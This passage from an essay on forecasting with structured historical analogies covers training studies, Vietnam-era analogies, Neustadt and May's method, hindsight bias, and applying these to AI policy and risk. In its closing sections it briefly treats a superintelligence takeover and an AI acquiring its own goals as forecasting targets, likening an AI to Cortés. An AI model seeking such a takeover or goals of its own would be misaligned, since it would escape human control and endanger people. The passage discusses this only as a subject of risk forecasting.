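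Better evidence comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved the accuracy of forecasters' probabilities by 6 to 11% over four years, compared with forecasters randomly assigned to receive no training. The course taught people to look for classes of comparable past events, but it also taught other techniques, so the researchers couldn't say how much the comparisons contributed.

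### An example from AI

The procedure suits questions with a few clear outcomes and a deadline. Suppose an administrator asks whether, by the end of 2030, the United States and China will have agreed to let each other's inspectors check how companies train large AI models. The possible outcomes are an agreement with inspections, an agreement without them, and no agreement. One expert might answer as follows.

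| Past case | Main similarity | Main difference | Outcome | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946 | A new technology with both military and civilian uses | Only one side had the bomb | No agreement | 6 |
| First SALT agreement, 1972 | Two rivals with large programmes | Satellites could count launchers | Limits without inspections | 5 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Rivals who wanted proof that the other side was complying | The missiles had no civilian value | Agreement with inspections | 3 |

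The rule selects the 1946 case, so the forecast is no agreement. If the expert had rated SALT two points higher, the forecast would have been limits without inspections. The ratings are still judgements, but a critic can see each one and argue, for example, that having the bomb first matters more or less than the expert thought. The administrator would then compare this forecast with those of the other experts, giving particular attention to anyone who had taken part in arms talks.

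### How leaders choose comparisons

Political leaders rarely work this way. Blair and colleagues recount that the historian Ernest May, in an earlier book, found that policymakers tend to take the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions to fight in Vietnam. He argued that analogies helped officials define the situation, judge what was at stake, find a response, and assess whether that response would succeed, whether it was right and how dangerous it was.

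Khong thought the Korean War was the most influential analogy. Officials remembered that the United States had saved South Korea from a communist invasion, which made intervention in Vietnam seem both necessary and likely to work. They also remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border. In Khong's view, this helps explain why President Johnson increased the bombing gradually instead of choosing a much heavier attack. George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared Vietnam instead to France's defeat there in 1954, which gave a better forecast. His colleagues rejected the comparison, arguing that America was far stronger than France and wasn't fighting to keep a colony.

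An essay on AI metaphors published by the Rockefeller Foundation describes the same debate differently. In its account, people who compared Vietnam to Munich wanted escalation, and people who compared it to Korea feared a quagmire. Both descriptions can be true of different officials. The Korean War saved a country but also became long, bloody and unpopular, so it could support opposite policies depending on which part someone remembered.

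It is hard to prove that an analogy caused a decision, since an official who already wanted to intervene could have picked Korea as a justification. Khong's best answer is that officials also used their analogies in private, and that the Korea analogy explains how they intervened as well as why. But his evidence comes from records of one war, and it can't show how often leaders would have decided differently with another comparison in mind.

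May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to write down what is known, unclear and presumed before relying on a comparison, and then to list the likenesses and differences between the past case and the present one. One of their main examples is the swine flu of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, tests found a virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. That likeness alarmed officials. But investigators found no sustained spread outside the base, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many victims in 1918. A written list would have shown President Ford these differences before he announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

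Russell Alexander, a public health expert on the advisory committee, asked what new evidence would persuade his colleagues to change course, for example by storing the vaccine unless the virus appeared elsewhere. The committee didn't pursue the question, but Neustadt and May recommend that officials ask it routinely. The question is just as useful for AI. Someone who expects AI systems to behave like Cortés, or like electricity, should be able to say which observation in the next few years would make them drop the comparison.

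The Rockefeller Foundation's essay applies the advice about differences to proposals for regulating AI. An "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines, suggests that the government should inspect AI products before companies sell them. An "MPAA for AI", after the American film studios' trade association, suggests that the industry should regulate itself. Both comparisons hide that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a distinct industry with one kind of product. Listing the differences would make that clear, though people would still have to decide whether to regulate the models, their uses or both.

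Neustadt and May support their method with case histories rather than a trial comparing officials who made lists with officials who didn't. Green and Armstrong's experts did list similarities and differences, but as one part of a longer procedure. Case histories also make past mistakes look easier to avoid than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to judge the chances of several outcomes from the facts in it. Readers who had learned that the British won put the chance of a British victory at about 57%, compared with about 34% among readers who didn't know the result. People who know that Tenochtitlan fell may similarly overestimate how likely Cortés was to succeed, and so how likely an AI system is to succeed at a similar conquest. People who know that the Year 2000 problem passed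 quietly may instead underestimate how likely it was to cause serious harm, and so underestimate the risk from AI.

### Events without precedent

The experiments on persuasion probably apply to AI, since people form opinions about it in the same way as they do about foreign crises. The findings on accuracy are harder to extend. Green and Armstrong tested forecasts of pay disputes, business deals and a quarrel over water, for which experts could find several precedents, often from their own experience. The outcomes were clear and soon known. A takeover by a superintelligence has no close precedent, and there may be no opportunity to score the forecasts afterwards.

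Forecasters can still use structured analogies on parts of the question. They could ask whether a government will shut down a system that its banks depend on, or whether a company will delay a profitable product after a failed safety test. Both questions have precedents, and experts who were involved in them. The answers would be informative even if nobody agreed about superintelligence.

Combining estimates for separate steps is risky because their errors can compound. Suppose a takeover requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 33%. A forecaster who underestimates each step at 60% would arrive at about 8%, which is too low by a factor of about four. Errors could just as easily make the estimate too high. Historical cases also offer little help with a step such as a machine acquiring goals of its own, so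 the forecaster would need another basis for the least certain estimate.

A precedent can also be too recent to support a conclusion. Green and Armstrong recount that when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, officials relied on a comparison with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil. A few years of using AI without a catastrophe is a similarly short record, and most of it comes from systems much less capable than the ones people worry about.
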